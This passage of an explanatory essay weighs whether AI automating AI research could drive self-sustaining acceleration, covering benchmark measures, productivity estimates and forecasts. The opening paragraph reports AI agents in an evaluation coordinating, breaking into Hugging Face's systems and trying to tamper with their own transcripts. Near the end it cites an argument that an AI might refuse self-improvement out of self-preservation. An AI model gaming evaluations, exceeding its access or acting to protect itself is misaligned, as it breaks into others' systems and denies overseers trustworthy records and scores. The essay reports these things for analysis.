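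The evaluator is another weak point. Laboratories judge new models by benchmarks, by their researchers' opinions and by what customers will pay for, and AI systems sometimes cheat on the benchmarks. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on a cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly in isolation from one another. Many coordinated, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. If agents like these ran a laboratory's research unattended, a rising score would be poor evidence of progress, as it was with EURISKO's H59.

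### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether today's loop can sustain itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort and software efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is roughly 1.
2. Tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points.
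3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly triple research effort in turn. This works out at about 15% more research effort for each point.

They then estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

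The real gain is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

This is a good reason to think the loop was below the threshold on average over that period, but it is weaker evidence about the newest models. The gain per point is almost certainly rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average can therefore stay below 15% even after the gain from the latest point has risen above it.

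### The case that the threshold is near

Chan and colleagues think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. If the trend in time horizons since 2024 continues, then by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take a person several months. AI research may also be easier to automate than most work, because it is done almost entirely on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies that want to automate it know the work better than anyone.

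People from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write them. They know more than outsiders about what the systems can do, but may also be inclined to believe in their companies' plans. The claim about newer systems is not independent evidence, because it relies on Cunningham and colleagues' work.

Some forecasts also concern only automation. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Even if that happens, progress would accelerate only if r were above 1 and experiments did not slow it.

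### The case that it is distant or absent

AI may speed up some parts of research until the other parts become the bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, the best possible version is only twice as fast.

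AI might improve most at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and these may be enough to make training more efficient. Progress could then accelerate without much effect on abilities that are harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

If Whitfill and Wu's second result is right, there may be no threshold to reach, because no level of AI ability would make the loop sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips. More chips would help, and AI companies can buy them with the money AI earns. But this brings factories, power stations and investors into the loop, so each round takes much longer. Expansion also depends on public consent, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

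Forecasters were doubtful even about a moderate acceleration. In August 2025 METR asked how likely it was that effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with exceptional records. AI has advanced a good deal since then, so these figures may now be too low. The law professor Peter Salib gives a different reason for doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a capable AI might decline to improve itself because a more capable successor could threaten it, much as advanced AI could threaten people.

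The laboratories could settle much of this dispute with data they already have or could easily collect. Tadepalli finds that knowing just the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
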